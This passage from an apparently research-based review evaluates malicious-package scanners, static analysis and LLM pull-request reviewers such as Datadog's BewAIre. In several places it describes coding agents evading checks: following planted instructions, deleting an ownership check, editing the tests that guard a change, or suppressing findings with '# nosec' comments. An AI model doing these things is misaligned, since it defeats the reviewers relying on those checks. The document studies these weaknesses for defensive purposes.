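GuardDog's success may depend more on detecting install scripts than its use of taint analysis would suggest. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 2.2 percent of npm packages declared install scripts, compared with about 82 percent of the malicious versions in their own data. A scanner that simply flagged every package with an install script would therefore have a recall of about 82 percent and a false positive rate of about 2 percent, close to GuardDog's 90 and 2.5 percent. The comparison is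 rough because the 2.2 percent covers npm as a whole, while GuardDog's false positive rate was measured on popular packages. Still, it suggests that a scanner can score well by recognising one common habit of attackers, and that its score could drop quickly if attackers stopped using install scripts.

### How detectors age

The malware on npm has already changed enough that some scanners miss much more of it. SAP's decision tree caught 87.15 percent of the malicious versions from 2021 but only 39.49 percent of those from 2023. ProfMal's detection rate fell from 90.42 to 65.93 percent over the same two years, and Cerebro's fell from 76.61 percent in 2022 to 27.04 percent in 2024–25.

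Guo and colleagues found that attacks had become less sophisticated. The average number of sensitive function calls in a malicious package fell from 12.52 in 2021 to 6.82 in 2023. SAP was trained to recognise elaborate malware, but a package that does one harmful thing in a few plain lines looks much like an ordinary small package. They call this growing resemblance between malicious and harmless code "concept convergence".

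IntelGuard stayed above 91 percent from 2021 onwards, while GuardDog dipped and then recovered to 91.42 percent. Guo and colleagues ran one fixed version of each tool on malware from every year, so GuardDog's recovery shows that the rules in that version suited the malware of 2024–25, perhaps because Datadog had written some of them with recent attacks in mind. The experiment can't really show that the recovery came from people updating the rules, which is the explanation Guo and colleagues give.

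Research on Python packages supports the general pattern. In *MALGUARD*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on packages from 2021 and 2022 and tested them on later ones. XGBoost, a common method, had a recall of 80.3 percent on packages from the same period, 59.0 percent on those from 2023 and 53.4 percent on those from 2024. When they mixed all the years and split the packages at random, its recall was 98.4 percent. A random split lets a detector train on malware from the same period as the test, and often from the same campaign, which a scanner in daily use cannot do. Detection rates from random splits are therefore a poor guide to how well a scanner will detect future malware.

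### GuardDog and language models on Python packages

GuardDog doesn't learn from examples, but its rules can also become outdated. In the Python study, Guo and colleagues measured a recall of 94.42 percent on their main test set and 68.12 percent on a newer set, whose malicious packages they collected up to July 2024. Gao and colleagues also tested GuardDog on Python packages and found a recall of 82.6 percent. The npm result of 89.92 percent is towards the upper end of this wide range.

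The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the published numbers don't quite fit together. GuardDog missed 263 of the 1,097 malicious packages in the newer set, which would make its recall 76 percent. The scanner may have failed to process some packages, and the two figures may count those differently. Either way, GuardDog missed roughly a quarter to a third of the newer malware, and a team that relied on it alone would have installed those packages without a warning.

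PyGuard did much better on the same set, with a recall of 94.14 percent. It reduces code to a sequence of actions, such as reading a file, encoding it and sending it, and compares the sequence with 304 patterns drawn from malware and from earlier tools' mistakes. Most patterns are enough to classify the code. For ambiguous ones, PyGuard retrieves similar malicious and harmless cases and has a language model compare them. The same model, GPT-4.1, had a recall of 78.76 percent without this added knowledge. This is better evidence that retrieval helps than the comparison between SocketAI and IntelGuard, because here the added knowledge was the main difference.

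PyGuard missed only 19 malicious packages in the main test set. Eight contained no harmful code themselves but required another package that did, six fetched their harmful code from elsewhere when they ran, and five kept it in non-Python files. A scanner can check only the files it has, so a clean result for one package doesn't cover its dependencies or any code it downloads when it runs.

Language models used alone can also err in the opposite direction from SocketAI, by flagging harmless packages. This was the usual failure in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models with five styles of prompt each. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. Precision fell below 50 percent in 51 percent of the combinations of model and settings, while recall fell that low in only 1.6 percent.

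Models prompted with only the task averaged an F1 score of 0.74, while those also given a few worked examples averaged 0.23. GPT-4.1 was the exception and made no mistakes when given the examples. IntelGuard's success therefore probably depends on showing the model examples relevant to the code in question, and on the model being good enough to use them.

Ryan and colleagues assembled 4,070 packages but, to save computing costs, ran this detection test on only 10 malicious and 93 benign ones, with one file from each. The benign packages were all short, at no more than 260 lines. Missing one malicious package lowers recall by ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank individual models. The excess of false alarms is more credible because it appeared across so many settings. However, most of the models were small open ones, and the best, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so stronger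 models may well raise fewer false alarms.

### What the rates mean for a working team

To work out GuardDog's precision in daily use, where malware is much rarer than in the npm test set, one first needs its false positive rate:

- GuardDog correctly flagged 0.8992 × 6,420 ≈ 5,773 malicious versions.
- These were 96.99 percent of its alarms, so it raised 5,773 / 0.9699 ≈ 5,952 alarms in all.
- The other 179 alarms were false, and 179 / 7,288 ≈ 2.5 percent.

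Now suppose that one package in 1,000 is malicious. The precision formula from the first section gives

(0.8992 × 0.001) / (0.8992 × 0.001 + 0.0246 × 0.999) ≈ 3.5 percent.

If 100 of 100,000 packages were malicious, GuardDog would flag 90 of them along with about 2,450 harmless packages, so about 27 of every 28 alarms would be false.

The benign packages in the npm study were popular, and popular packages raise more false alarms than randomly chosen ones, partly because they contain more code. GuardDog might therefore do better across the whole registry. But even with a tenth as many false alarms, nearly three in four of its alarms would still be false. The higher false-alarm rate for popular packages is also more relevant to developers and their agents, because those are mostly what they install.

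The rate of one malicious package in 1,000 is only an assumption. Gao and colleagues monitored 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over five weeks and found 113 previously unknown malicious ones, or about one in 570. Guo and colleagues used PyGuard to find 219 among 8,249 new packages, or about one in 38. GuardDog's precision would be about 6 percent at the first rate and 50 percent at the second. The same scanner, with the same recall, is thus far more useful to a registry that checks new uploads than to a team that installs mostly established packages.

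Combining scanners can help, but the best combination depends on which errors matter. A union flags a package if either tool does, and an intersection flags it only if both do. The table uses the npm results and again assumes that one package in 1,000 is malicious.

| Scanner or combination | Recall | F1 in the npm study | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 89.92% | 93.32% | 3.5% |
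| IntelGuard | 93.82% | 95.98% | 6% |
| IntelGuard or MalPacDetector (SVM) | 97.24% | 97.02% | 3.3% |
| GuardDog and IntelGuard together | 86.32% | 92.44% | 18% |

The union of IntelGuard and MalPacDetector had the best F1 score of any pair. Guo and colleagues explain that a useful partner finds malware the first tool misses without adding many false alarms. Packj adds too many false alarms. Paired with GuardDog, it could catch at most the 647 malicious versions that GuardDog missed, but it would add 6,015 false alarms. Pairing two versions of SAP catches little extra malware, because they measure the same properties and miss nearly the same packages.

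The pair with the best F1 score has the worst precision in the table when malware is rare. Requiring GuardDog and IntelGuard to agree lowers the F1 score but makes each alarm about five times as likely to be real as one from GuardDog alone. It also misses about 14 percent of the malware, compared with 3 percent for the union. A registry with analysts to check alarms might reasonably prefer the union. Requiring agreement looks more practical for a team that wants to block an agent's installations automatically.

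Running time supports the same conclusion. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package and SocketAI took 146. Guo and colleagues suggest running GuardDog on everything and sending only the suspicious packages to a language model. This arrangement is effectively an intersection, since the model checks only what GuardDog flags, and it can't reach the union's 97 percent recall. A first stage that flagged more packages would miss fewer malicious ones. In the Python study, Guo and colleagues passed OSSGadget's findings to a language model supplied with PyGuard's knowledge. False alarms fell from 2,000 to 192, while recall fell only from 88.38 to 87.57 percent.

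### Crude malware and subtle backdoors

Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3 percent of the malicious npm versions behind these numbers, and they suggest that attackers don't bother because npm doesn't scan packages before publication. The detection rates therefore partly reflect how little scanning the attackers expected. If registries or coding agents began to block whatever GuardDog flags, attackers would have a reason to test their packages against it first. Among the packages that did use evasion, IntelGuard caught at least two-thirds whatever the technique, while SAP's decision tree and Cerebro caught only 5 percent of those using one kind.

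A subtle backdoor would probably not be in the benchmark, because the experts kept only packages that they could recognise as malicious. If a login library accepted an expired token under one unusual condition, the experts might well mistake this for an oversight. The scanners' rules and training examples come from malware that steals data or runs commands, so 90 percent recall on such malware is no reason to expect the scanners to flag the library.

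## The view that rule-based code analysis misses deliberate backdoors

SAST rules describe weaknesses rather than malware, so a SAST tool could flag a login library that accepts an expired token without evidence of intent. The objection is that an attacker can choose a weakness that no rule describes.

### How static analysis decides

The simplest SAST rules match patterns. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) used three tools to look for vulnerabilities in AI-written bug fixes. One of them, Bandit, turns a Python file into a tree of its statements and searches the tree for common security problems. A rule might flag every call to an outdated hashing function, but it wouldn't flag a comment that mentions the function, because Bandit searches the tree rather than the raw text.

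Many weaknesses depend on where data comes from, which a pattern for one line can't express. Taint analysis handles these. Take three lines from a web application:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
database.execute(query)
```

The first line reads a name that a visitor typed, the second pastes it into a database command, and the third runs the command. A visitor can change what the command does by typing database code instead of a name, an attack called SQL injection. The tool marks `name` as tainted because an outsider controls it, and marks `query` as tainted because it contains `name`. The tool reports a finding when a tainted value reaches `database.execute`. If the developer passes the name to the database separately, as a parameter, the database treats it as plain data and a good rule reports nothing.

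To trace outside data through a program, a rule-based tool needs a list of the functions that bring the data in and the functions that are dangerous to pass it to. Sajadi and colleagues note that CodeQL and Semgrep come with this information for popular libraries. If a project uses an obscure database library, the tool may miss the dangerous call until somebody adds it to the list.

### A dropped ownership check

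Suppose a billing application contains this function:

```python
def show_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = invoices.get(invoice_id)
    if invoice.owner != user:
        raise Forbidden()
    return invoice
```

A developer asks an agent to tidy the file, and the agent's change deletes the `if` statement and the line below it. Any customer can now read anyone's invoice by changing the number in the web address. The application still works for honest users, so the developer may not notice.

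A SAST tool examines the code that is left, which fetches a record and returns it. The same code would be correct on a public blog, where everyone may read every post. The rule that an invoice is private to its owner appeared only in the deleted lines. Taint analysis doesn't help either, because the invoice number comes from the visitor but reaches the database safely, as a parameter.

A general rule could flag any function that fetches a record by a number the visitor supplies and contains nothing resembling a permission check. That rule would raise false alarms on the blog, and in the billing application it would have to recognise permission checks in whatever form the developers wrote them. The CWE catalogue has a class for missing authorization, so a tool could label the flaw if it found it.

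*From Verdict to Diagnosis*, a 2026 study of security review, includes a similar case in which a pull request trusts an identifier that the user's own software supplies, which creates a flaw in the authorization between projects. The study also allows for flaws that aren't visible in the diff, because a reviewer may have to read unchanged code elsewhere to see that a change is unsafe.

The application's developers can write a rule that works, because they know who may read an invoice. For example, they can create a single function that fetches an invoice and checks its owner, and forbid direct calls to `invoices.get` everywhere else. The rule then only has to find a forbidden call, which pattern matching does much better than finding a missing check. They can also write a test that logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice and confirms that the request is refused. This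 test fails if the check is removed, whichever file it was in.

Neither is foolproof. An agent that can edit the function can often edit the test in the same pull request. Giladi (2025) warns in *Guard your Codebase* that attackers can also modify the workflow files that run a project's checks, so someone other than the author of the change has to control those checks. A test also covers only the inputs its author thought of. If the change had kept the ownership check but skipped it whenever the web address contained a secret word, the test above would still have passed.

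### Where a specification can come from

To report a violation, a scanner needs a specification of correct behaviour. The rules that come with SAST tools work because some requirements hold for nearly every program. For example, text from a visitor should never become a database command, and a program should not use memory it has already released. Other requirements depend on the application, such as who may read an invoice or how long a password-reset link should last.

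A program's past behaviour can sometimes serve as the specification. *Not In My Git Yard* presents Lily, a tool that runs the program instead of only reading its code. Lily spends ten minutes running a new version on automatically varied inputs and records which types of system call each input causes. A system call is a request to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily reports a backdoor if an input causes a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't make on the same input.

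The researchers planted one backdoor in a commit (a recorded code change) to each of 13 programs and ran Lily 20 times on each. It detected the backdoor in 233 of 260 runs, or 90 percent, and raised a false alarm in 17 of 8,640 runs on harmless commits. Most of these backdoors did something conspicuous, such as running a command or encrypting the user's home directory. Lily would probably miss the dropped ownership check, because reading another user's invoice takes the same system calls as reading one's own.

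Lily also misses any behaviour that its inputs don't trigger. In a sample of 337 commits that changed code, the inputs reached only about 32 percent of the lines on average, mostly because the projects' own test set-ups were limited.

### Recall on real vulnerabilities

There is little good data on how much SAST tools find. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 static security analysers. In their evaluations, 182 papers showed that a tool could detect some vulnerabilities but gave no statistics beyond a count. Only 19 papers reported an F-score.

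The largest recent test is Tang, Zhang and Cai's *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026). They collected 20,000 versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects, half from before a security fix and half from after one. They ran several releases of CodeQL and of Infer, another static analyser, along with one configuration of Semgrep. Their recall figures are generous because they counted a version as flagged if a tool raised any alert in the files that the fix changed, even an alert unrelated to the vulnerability.

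The 2026 release of CodeQL flagged 20.7 percent of the vulnerable versions and 21.3 percent of the fixed ones. Semgrep flagged 46.5 and 47.9 percent. So an alert from either tool was no evidence that the vulnerability was present. CodeQL's recall had almost tripled since the 2021 release, but its alerts on fixed code had risen just as fast.

The code before and after a pull request that introduces a vulnerability is nearly identical, so a scanner checking it faces the same problem as one comparing a file with its repaired copy. That comparison is a hard test, and an alert on the repaired copy may point to some other real flaw. Tang and colleagues give an example from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. One CodeQL release raised the same overflow-style warning before and after a fix, because the fix rejected an empty length header and left the flagged line unchanged. If a pull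 request had removed that rejection, CodeQL's warnings would have stayed the same, and a check that reports only new warnings would have let it through.

When Tang and colleagues examined the cases where scores fell most sharply over time, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings involved a line the repair had changed. They chose extreme cases, so these proportions may not hold across the whole dataset. The real misses they found occurred either because the rules did not describe the defect or because the tool never analyzed the code.

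Other researchers have tested the tools on code written by language models:

- *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared the tools' results with human judgements of whether each sample contained one particular weakness.
- *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) used programs that worked but failed a security test or fell to an actual exploit.
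- *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) compared static analysis with exploits on 28,984 working pieces of code.

The table also includes *QLCoder* (2025), which tested CodeQL on 130 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. The last column gives the share of fixed or apparently secure code that the tool flagged. The two approximate figures are calculated from the published precision and the share of samples flagged.

| Study | What the tools examined | Tool | Recall | Fixed or secure code flagged |
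|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | C and C++ before and after fixes | CodeQL (2026) | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | The same | Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | The same | Infer 1.2 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| *QLCoder* | 130 recorded vulnerabilities | CodeQL | 20.0% | – |
| *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* | Model-written samples, judged by people | CodeQL | 34% | about 11% |
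| *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* | The same | Semgrep | 54% | about 31% |
| *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* | Model-written programs that fail security tests | Several analysers | 4.2–5.6% | – |
| *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* | Model-written web applications with a working exploit | Semgrep | 32.4% | – |
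| *A.S.E 2.0* | Model-written code with a working exploit | Static analysis queries | 60% | 27% |

These figures range from about 4 to 60 percent, so SAST's effectiveness can't be summarized in a single number. Even within one study, recall was about six times higher on one benchmark than on the other. The highest figure comes from *A.S.E 2.0*, whose queries also missed only 17 percent of the code versions with known vulnerabilities. The queries probably suited the flaws in that benchmark's code unusually well. A team that runs a scanner with its default rules on unfamiliar code can't count on the same result.

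Even so, the static analysis in *A.S.E 2.0* missed 40 percent of the exploitable code. Some of the misses were off-by-one bounds checks, which make a tempting disguise for a backdoor because the check is present but slightly wrong.

Rule-based analysis can also miss whole classes of weakness. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) looked for weaknesses from MITRE's Top 25 list in code from language models. CodeQL's existing queries found no instances of six of these weaknesses, and three of the six had no query.

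### Datadog's test on synthetic code

In *Introducing our open source AI-native SAST*, Delange and Shah compared Datadog's rule-based scanner with its newer one, which uses a language model to analyse code. They used the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of small synthetic test programs. Datadog was testing its own products, and the comparison did not include CodeQL or Semgrep.

The AI-based scanner had higher recall than the rule-based scanner in most categories. It found 86 percent of the SQL injections, compared with 63 percent for the rule-based scanner, and 90 percent of the command injections, compared with 59 percent. But it found 54 percent of the weak hashing algorithms, which a simple pattern can often identify, compared with 69 percent for the rule-based scanner.

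Delange and Shah write that recall on weaknesses like SQL injection was "at least three times higher", but in their table the ratio is only about 1.4 for SQL injection and 1.5 for command injection. The comparison may also be unfair to the rule-based scanner, because Datadog used a language model to filter false positives from its findings. The filter could only remove findings, and it may have removed some correct ones. The table doesn't include false positive rates for either scanner.

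Detecting SQL injection is a standard use of taint analysis, and the test programs are much simpler than a real application. If a rule-based scanner with a filter still misses 37 percent of the cases, its built-in rules cannot be relied on even for familiar weaknesses. None of the categories in the comparison resembles the dropped ownership check, so the results provide little evidence about whether either scanner would catch it.

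### Tests on planted backdoors

No published study appears to have tested CodeQL or Semgrep on backdoors deliberately hidden in source changes and reported how many they caught. This gap is serious because such a measurement would settle whether rule-based analysis misses deliberate backdoors.

*Not In My Git Yard* comes closest, with its 13 backdoored commits. It claims that the automated checks projects already run can't detect such commits, but its experiments measure Lily, not the existing checks. The claim seems too strong for one of the paper's own examples, hard-coded credentials, because SAST tools commonly have rules for those. Running a few SAST tools on the same 13 commits would be an easy way to check.

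NIST's *Deprecated test suite* also contains synthetic backdoors, including trapdoors that open a network connection for outsiders and time bombs that go off when a counter reaches a certain value. Many of the trapdoor cases are the same backdoor wrapped in a different control structure, such as a loop or a `switch` statement. They also have no harmless counterparts, so a tool that flagged every program that listens for network connections would get a perfect score on them but be useless on a real web server.

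Ordinary bugs planted by researchers are an unreliable substitute for real ones. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes a NIST exercise that ran static analysis tools on both existing and injected bugs. The tools found the two kinds at different rates in every test program, which Delaitre and colleagues took as a sign that the injected bugs needed improvement. The tools also caught simple bugs more readily than complex ones, so a saboteur who wants to avoid detection can choose complex ones.

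*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that participants in an industry discussion found "no silver bullet for detecting malicious commits" and no reliable automated method. One argument was that the task is a version of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect detector but not a useful one. The same theoretical limit applies to detecting SQL injection, and taint rules still find many of those vulnerabilities.

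Without a direct test, we have to rely on the vulnerability studies, and how well they predict detection depends on the backdoor. If an agent leaves out a check by accident, or because of a planted instruction that nobody has tuned to avoid scanners, the result may be identical to an ordinary vulnerability. A scanner will then catch it about as often as it catches that type of vulnerability. A careful attacker can run the same free scanner first and rewrite the backdoor until the scanner no longer flags it, so the measured recall is only an upper limit on how often scanners catch such backdoors.

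An agent can have a similar effect without malicious intent. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* examines set-ups in which a model receives a scanner's findings and repairs its own code. Once the model has fixed everything the scanner flagged, running the same scanner on the pull request will find little, so a clean result adds almost no reassurance.

The vulnerability studies may underestimate how well rules detect crude attacks. Their datasets contain coding mistakes, not disguised programs that download further malware, and rules can be good at recognising such programs.

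### The case for deterministic rules

Giladi, a researcher at the security firm Apiiro, published a set of Semgrep rules for finding malicious code rather than mistakes. The rules mainly target obfuscation (code deliberately made hard to read) and programs that execute text or downloaded data as code. Apiiro also released a free app that runs such checks on pull requests and can block a merge until a reviewer approves it.

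In Giladi's own test, these rules and the app's additional detectors caught 94.3 percent of malicious samples from PyPI and 88.4 percent of those from npm. Rules for obfuscation accounted for about two-thirds of the unique detections. Apiiro ran the detectors on tens of thousands of customers' codebases and reports very few false positives. These rules could complement GuardDog, which is weak on packages that build or decode code as they run.

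The samples were published packages, so the rates don't carry over to pull requests. Giladi writes that nearly all the missed samples were basic data theft or malware downloads, which he had left out of scope. The rules detect attempts to hide code, so they miss malicious code that isn't hidden. For example, deleting an ownership check leaves no obfuscated code for them to detect. Giladi concedes that sophisticated, targeted attacks need deeper analysis.

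Rules also work well for finding secrets such as cloud access keys, because many have a fixed, recognisable format. If an agent copies one into a file, a rule can match the format without analysing what the program does.

Rule-based scans are also repeatable. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), which scanned projects before and after AI-written changes, gives reproducibility as a reason for choosing Semgrep. When a rule blocks a merge, a developer can read the rule and see why. However, Bandit and Semgrep by default ignore findings on lines marked `# nosec` and `nosemgrep`, respectively, so an agent can suppress a finding by adding the comment. A team should therefore check any such comment that a pull request adds.

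Scans are also less uniform in practice than repeatable rules would suggest. Tang and colleagues found messages about parsing problems or timeouts in 79 percent of their Semgrep cases, although every run reported success. Semgrep may have skipped part of the code in those cases, and a team that checked only the final status wouldn't know. Upgrades are a smaller worry. They cite a test of 114 CodeQL versions on 3,993 known vulnerabilities, in which the tool stopped detecting only 21 after a version change.

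Rule-based analysis is usually cheaper than AI-based scanning. Delange and Shah acknowledge that AI-based scanning needs several model calls per analysis and becomes "prohibitively expensive" at scale without careful design. To limit this expense, Datadog scans the whole repository once and then rescans only files whose content or context has changed. Deep static analysis can also be slow, however. In tests by Tang and colleagues, two queries alone could use up a 12-hour limit.

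*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) offers weaker support for rule-based analysis than its results suggest. An agent running on small open models did worse than Bandit on three code repositories and produced noisier output. But the researchers used Bandit's findings as the correct answers, so the agent could at best have tied. The experiment shows that small models are poor at imitating Bandit, but it doesn't establish that they are poor at finding vulnerabilities.

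The best argument for rules is that teams can add their own. *SAGA* (2026) tested an analyser with a library of purpose-written definitions on 108 vulnerabilities. The analyser detected all of them with one false positive, and it beat Bandit, Semgrep and two other tools. The comparison favours SAGA because the other tools ran with their default settings and no custom rules, but it shows that static analysis can find far more when somebody has described what to look for.

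Language models can now do some of the expert work of writing those descriptions. *QLCoder* uses a model to write a CodeQL query for a known vulnerability. About half of its queries detected the vulnerability and raised no false alarm on the fixed version, whereas CodeQL's standard queries had a recall of 20 percent on the same set. Each *QLCoder* query targets a flaw that somebody has already found, so these queries would be most useful for stopping an agent from bringing back an old vulnerability or repeating it in another file.

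To catch a flaw that nobody has seen before, the team has to state its requirements in advance. The rule that forbids direct calls to `invoices.get` takes a few minutes to write, but only after someone has thought about who should be able to read an invoice. A large application has hundreds of such requirements, and many exist only in code that an agent can change.

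## The view that AI reviewers can recognise malicious intent

A colleague who read the change to the billing application might well notice the missing ownership check without a written rule. The developer asked the agent to tidy a file, which doesn't require letting customers read each other's invoices. Supporters of AI reviewers argue that a language model can compare what a change is supposed to do with what it does in the same way.

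In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues draw on their work at Datadog, which handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, to argue that AI reviewers can recognise malicious intent. They value static analysis but argue that it mainly catches known bad patterns and doesn't detect intent. An attacker can add a dangerous capability without leaving an obvious trace, while a legitimate change to a system's permissions can look just like abuse. The second example is also a problem for AI reviewers, because if the harmful and harmless changes look the same, a model needs evidence of intent from outside the code.

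### How BewAIre reviews a pull request

Datadog's reviewer, BewAIre, began as a hackday experiment. The version that Lamb and colleagues describe works in four steps:

1. It collects pull requests merged into the default branches of Datadog's repositories.
2. It extracts each diff and adds metadata, such as the author and the type of repository.
3. A language model classifies the change as benign or malicious and writes out its reasons.
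4. The verdict goes to Datadog's monitoring system, which alerts security engineers to malicious changes.

By early 2026, BewAIre also checked pull requests as soon as somebody opened them, but even that can be too late to prevent harm. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe an alert that arrived 33 seconds after an attacker opened a pull request. By then, the project's build system had already run the attacker's command.

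The model was less accurate on large diffs, and attackers like to hide small changes in huge dependency upgrades. BewAIre therefore splits large diffs into chunks, between files if possible and otherwise between lines. The model judges each chunk, and BewAIre calls the whole pull request malicious if the model flags any of them. This prevents harmless chunks from outweighing a harmful one, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each chunk had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless diff of 20 chunks would have about an 18 percent chance of being flagged. An attacker might also spread malicious code across chunks, for example by reading an access key in one file and sending it away in another, so that neither part looks suspicious alone.

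The published verdicts are impressive as explanations. In March 2025 attackers altered tj-actions, a widely used component for automated builds on GitHub. BewAIre identified an encoded script in the commit that stole secrets from the build server's memory, and also noted a misleading commit message and a missing signature. But this is a fairly easy case. Apiiro's rules for hidden code might also have flagged the script, so the example doesn't show that a language model can catch attacks that rules miss.

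When a coding agent follows a planted instruction and submits a malicious change under a trusted employee's account, the author metadata can make the change look safer to an AI reviewer than it is.

### What the accuracy figures imply

Lamb and colleagues tested BewAIre on hundreds of pull requests and report over 99.3 percent accuracy, over 93.5 percent balanced accuracy, and a false positive rate of 0.03 percent, down from over 10 percent in the first prototypes. BewAIre also caught every malicious commit linked to the known npm compromises in Datadog's own malware dataset.

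The accuracy figure reveals little about recall, because most of the test set was probably harmless. Balanced accuracy is more useful. It is the mean of recall and the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless changes that the tool correctly leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = (recall + true negative rate) / 2.

The true negative rate can't exceed 100 percent, so recall must be at least 2 × 93.5 − 100 = 87 percent. That would be a good result, but the tool could still miss up to 13 percent of malicious changes.

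The two accuracy figures also roughly indicate how many malicious changes the test included. If both are close to their stated minimums and nearly all the errors were misses, then the misses make up 0.7 percent of the test set and 13 percent of the malicious changes, so about 5 percent of the set was malicious. A set of 500 pull requests would then contain about 27 malicious ones, of which BewAIre would have missed three or four. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 percent to the high nineties.

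The false positive rate of 0.03 percent can't have come from a test set with 700 harmless changes, because one false alarm would make the rate 0.14 percent. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Supporting a claim of 0.03 percent would take about 10,000 harmless changes with no false alarms.

Datadog could have collected that many in production. It ran BewAIre for several months without automatically acting on the results, while security staff labelled each alert as true or false. This measures false alarms well but recall poorly, because nobody investigates the thousands of changes that raise no alert.

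All of these data come from Datadog. Its staff labelled the pull requests and wrote some of the simulated attacks, and language models generated others. The staff then adjusted the prompt to avoid known mistakes, added new false alarms to the dataset, and told the tool to ignore certain safe patterns, such as demo environments. Lamb and colleagues don't mention a test set that was kept out of this tuning. The tuning probably made BewAIre better on Datadog's code, but another company's code would have different harmless oddities, so I would expect more false alarms there at first.

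### The second stage

By May 2026 Datadog had added a second, stronger model. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues explain in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that a cheap model screens every change and clears most of them, and an agent using the stronger model investigates any that look suspicious. The agent can open files, compare commits, look up dependencies in vulnerability databases and check the author's history. It can also find suspicious commits that somebody reverted to keep them out of the final diff.

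On 690 test diffs, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4 to 99.86 percent and cut false alarms from 17 to none. That leaves one error, which must be a missed malicious change. Doutre and colleagues don't report how many of the diffs were malicious. One miss would mean a recall of 99 percent with 100 malicious diffs, but only 90 percent with 10.

The 17 false alarms are hard to reconcile with the earlier claim of a 0.03 percent false positive rate. Even if all 690 diffs were harmless, 17 false alarms would be a rate of about 2.5 percent, some 80 times as high. The newer test may have contained more changes that looked dangerous, and Datadog had deliberately made the first stage more sensitive so that it would miss less. Either explanation means that the tool's false positive rate depends heavily on the test set or the settings.

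The second stage can't catch attacks that the first one clears, as is also the case when GuardDog screens packages for a language model. Doutre and colleagues found that the cheap model accepted web addresses that imitated Datadog's because it had no tools for checking them. They fixed this by having the system check an ordinary list of likely imitations before the model sees the change.

### Alerts in an ordinary week

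Small differences in the false positive rate matter a great deal to the security staff who receive the alerts. The table assumes 10,000 pull requests a week, one of them malicious, and recall between 87 and 100 percent.

| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms a week | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | First prototypes | About 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
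| 2.5% | First stage alone on the 690 diffs | About 250 | Less than 1 in 250 |
| 0.03% | Datadog's published rate | About 3 | 1 in 4 or 5 |

At a false positive rate of 0.03 percent, most alerts are still false, but there are only about four a week, so an engineer can investigate each one properly. If malicious changes arrived only once every ten weeks, about one alert in 30 or 35 would be real, but the workload would still be small. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, there would be too many alerts for engineers to keep reading them.

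The two-stage version raised no false alarms on fewer than 690 harmless diffs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.4 percent, or about 40 false alarms a week. A team considering such a tool could measure the rate by running it silently on its own pull requests for a month and counting the false alarms.

### From pull requests to whole packages

Datadog has also extended BewAIre to published packages, which often have far more code than a pull request. Some packages were too long for the investigating agent to process whole. Doutre and colleagues tested several remedies on their collection of malicious packages and scored each by the share of correct verdicts, with a penalty for failed runs. Splitting packages into chunks scored 94.9 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for the original method.

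The best method scored 95.2 percent. It gives the agent a map of the package's file names, file sizes and function locations, and lets the agent open any file. The accuracy gain is small, but the method also eliminated failed runs and reduced costs. Doutre and colleagues estimate that a package of median size costs about 2.5 cents to review and one at the 90th percentile about 7 cents, assuming the cheap model clears 95 percent of packages.

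The updated system detected 95.5 percent of confirmed malicious packages. Doutre and colleagues describe its false positive rate as low but give no number. IntelGuard detected a similar share of npm malware, 93.82 percent, but the two tools were tested on different packages, so the figures don't show which is better.

BewAIre's advantage may lie more in speed. Datadog checks npm and PyPI every 10 minutes for new versions of packages that it or its customers use. When attackers compromised the npm package node-ipc in May 2026, BewAIre flagged it within 5 minutes, and Datadog had warned its customers within 50. Public malware records can take up to three days to appear. But Datadog monitors a chosen list of important packages, which would probably not include a package that an attacker has just registered under a name that language models invent.

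Doutre and colleagues concede that their system is "not foolproof". In the conference listing *BewAIre detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Datadog presents the tool as a guide to the changes where human reviewers' judgement matters most.

### The argument for replacing human inspection

*The End of Code Review*, by Monperrus (2026) of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, goes much further. It argues that coding agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of what has changed.

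Much of Monperrus's case is about the weakness of human review. He cites Microsoft researchers' conclusion that code reviews rarely catch deep logic errors, and an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on reviews. AI agents make both problems worse because they produce more code than people can read, and the code looks plausible. A tired reviewer approves it because it seems correct and passes the tests, so the approval gives only an appearance of safety. Monperrus would have an independent agent review agent-written code and bring in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

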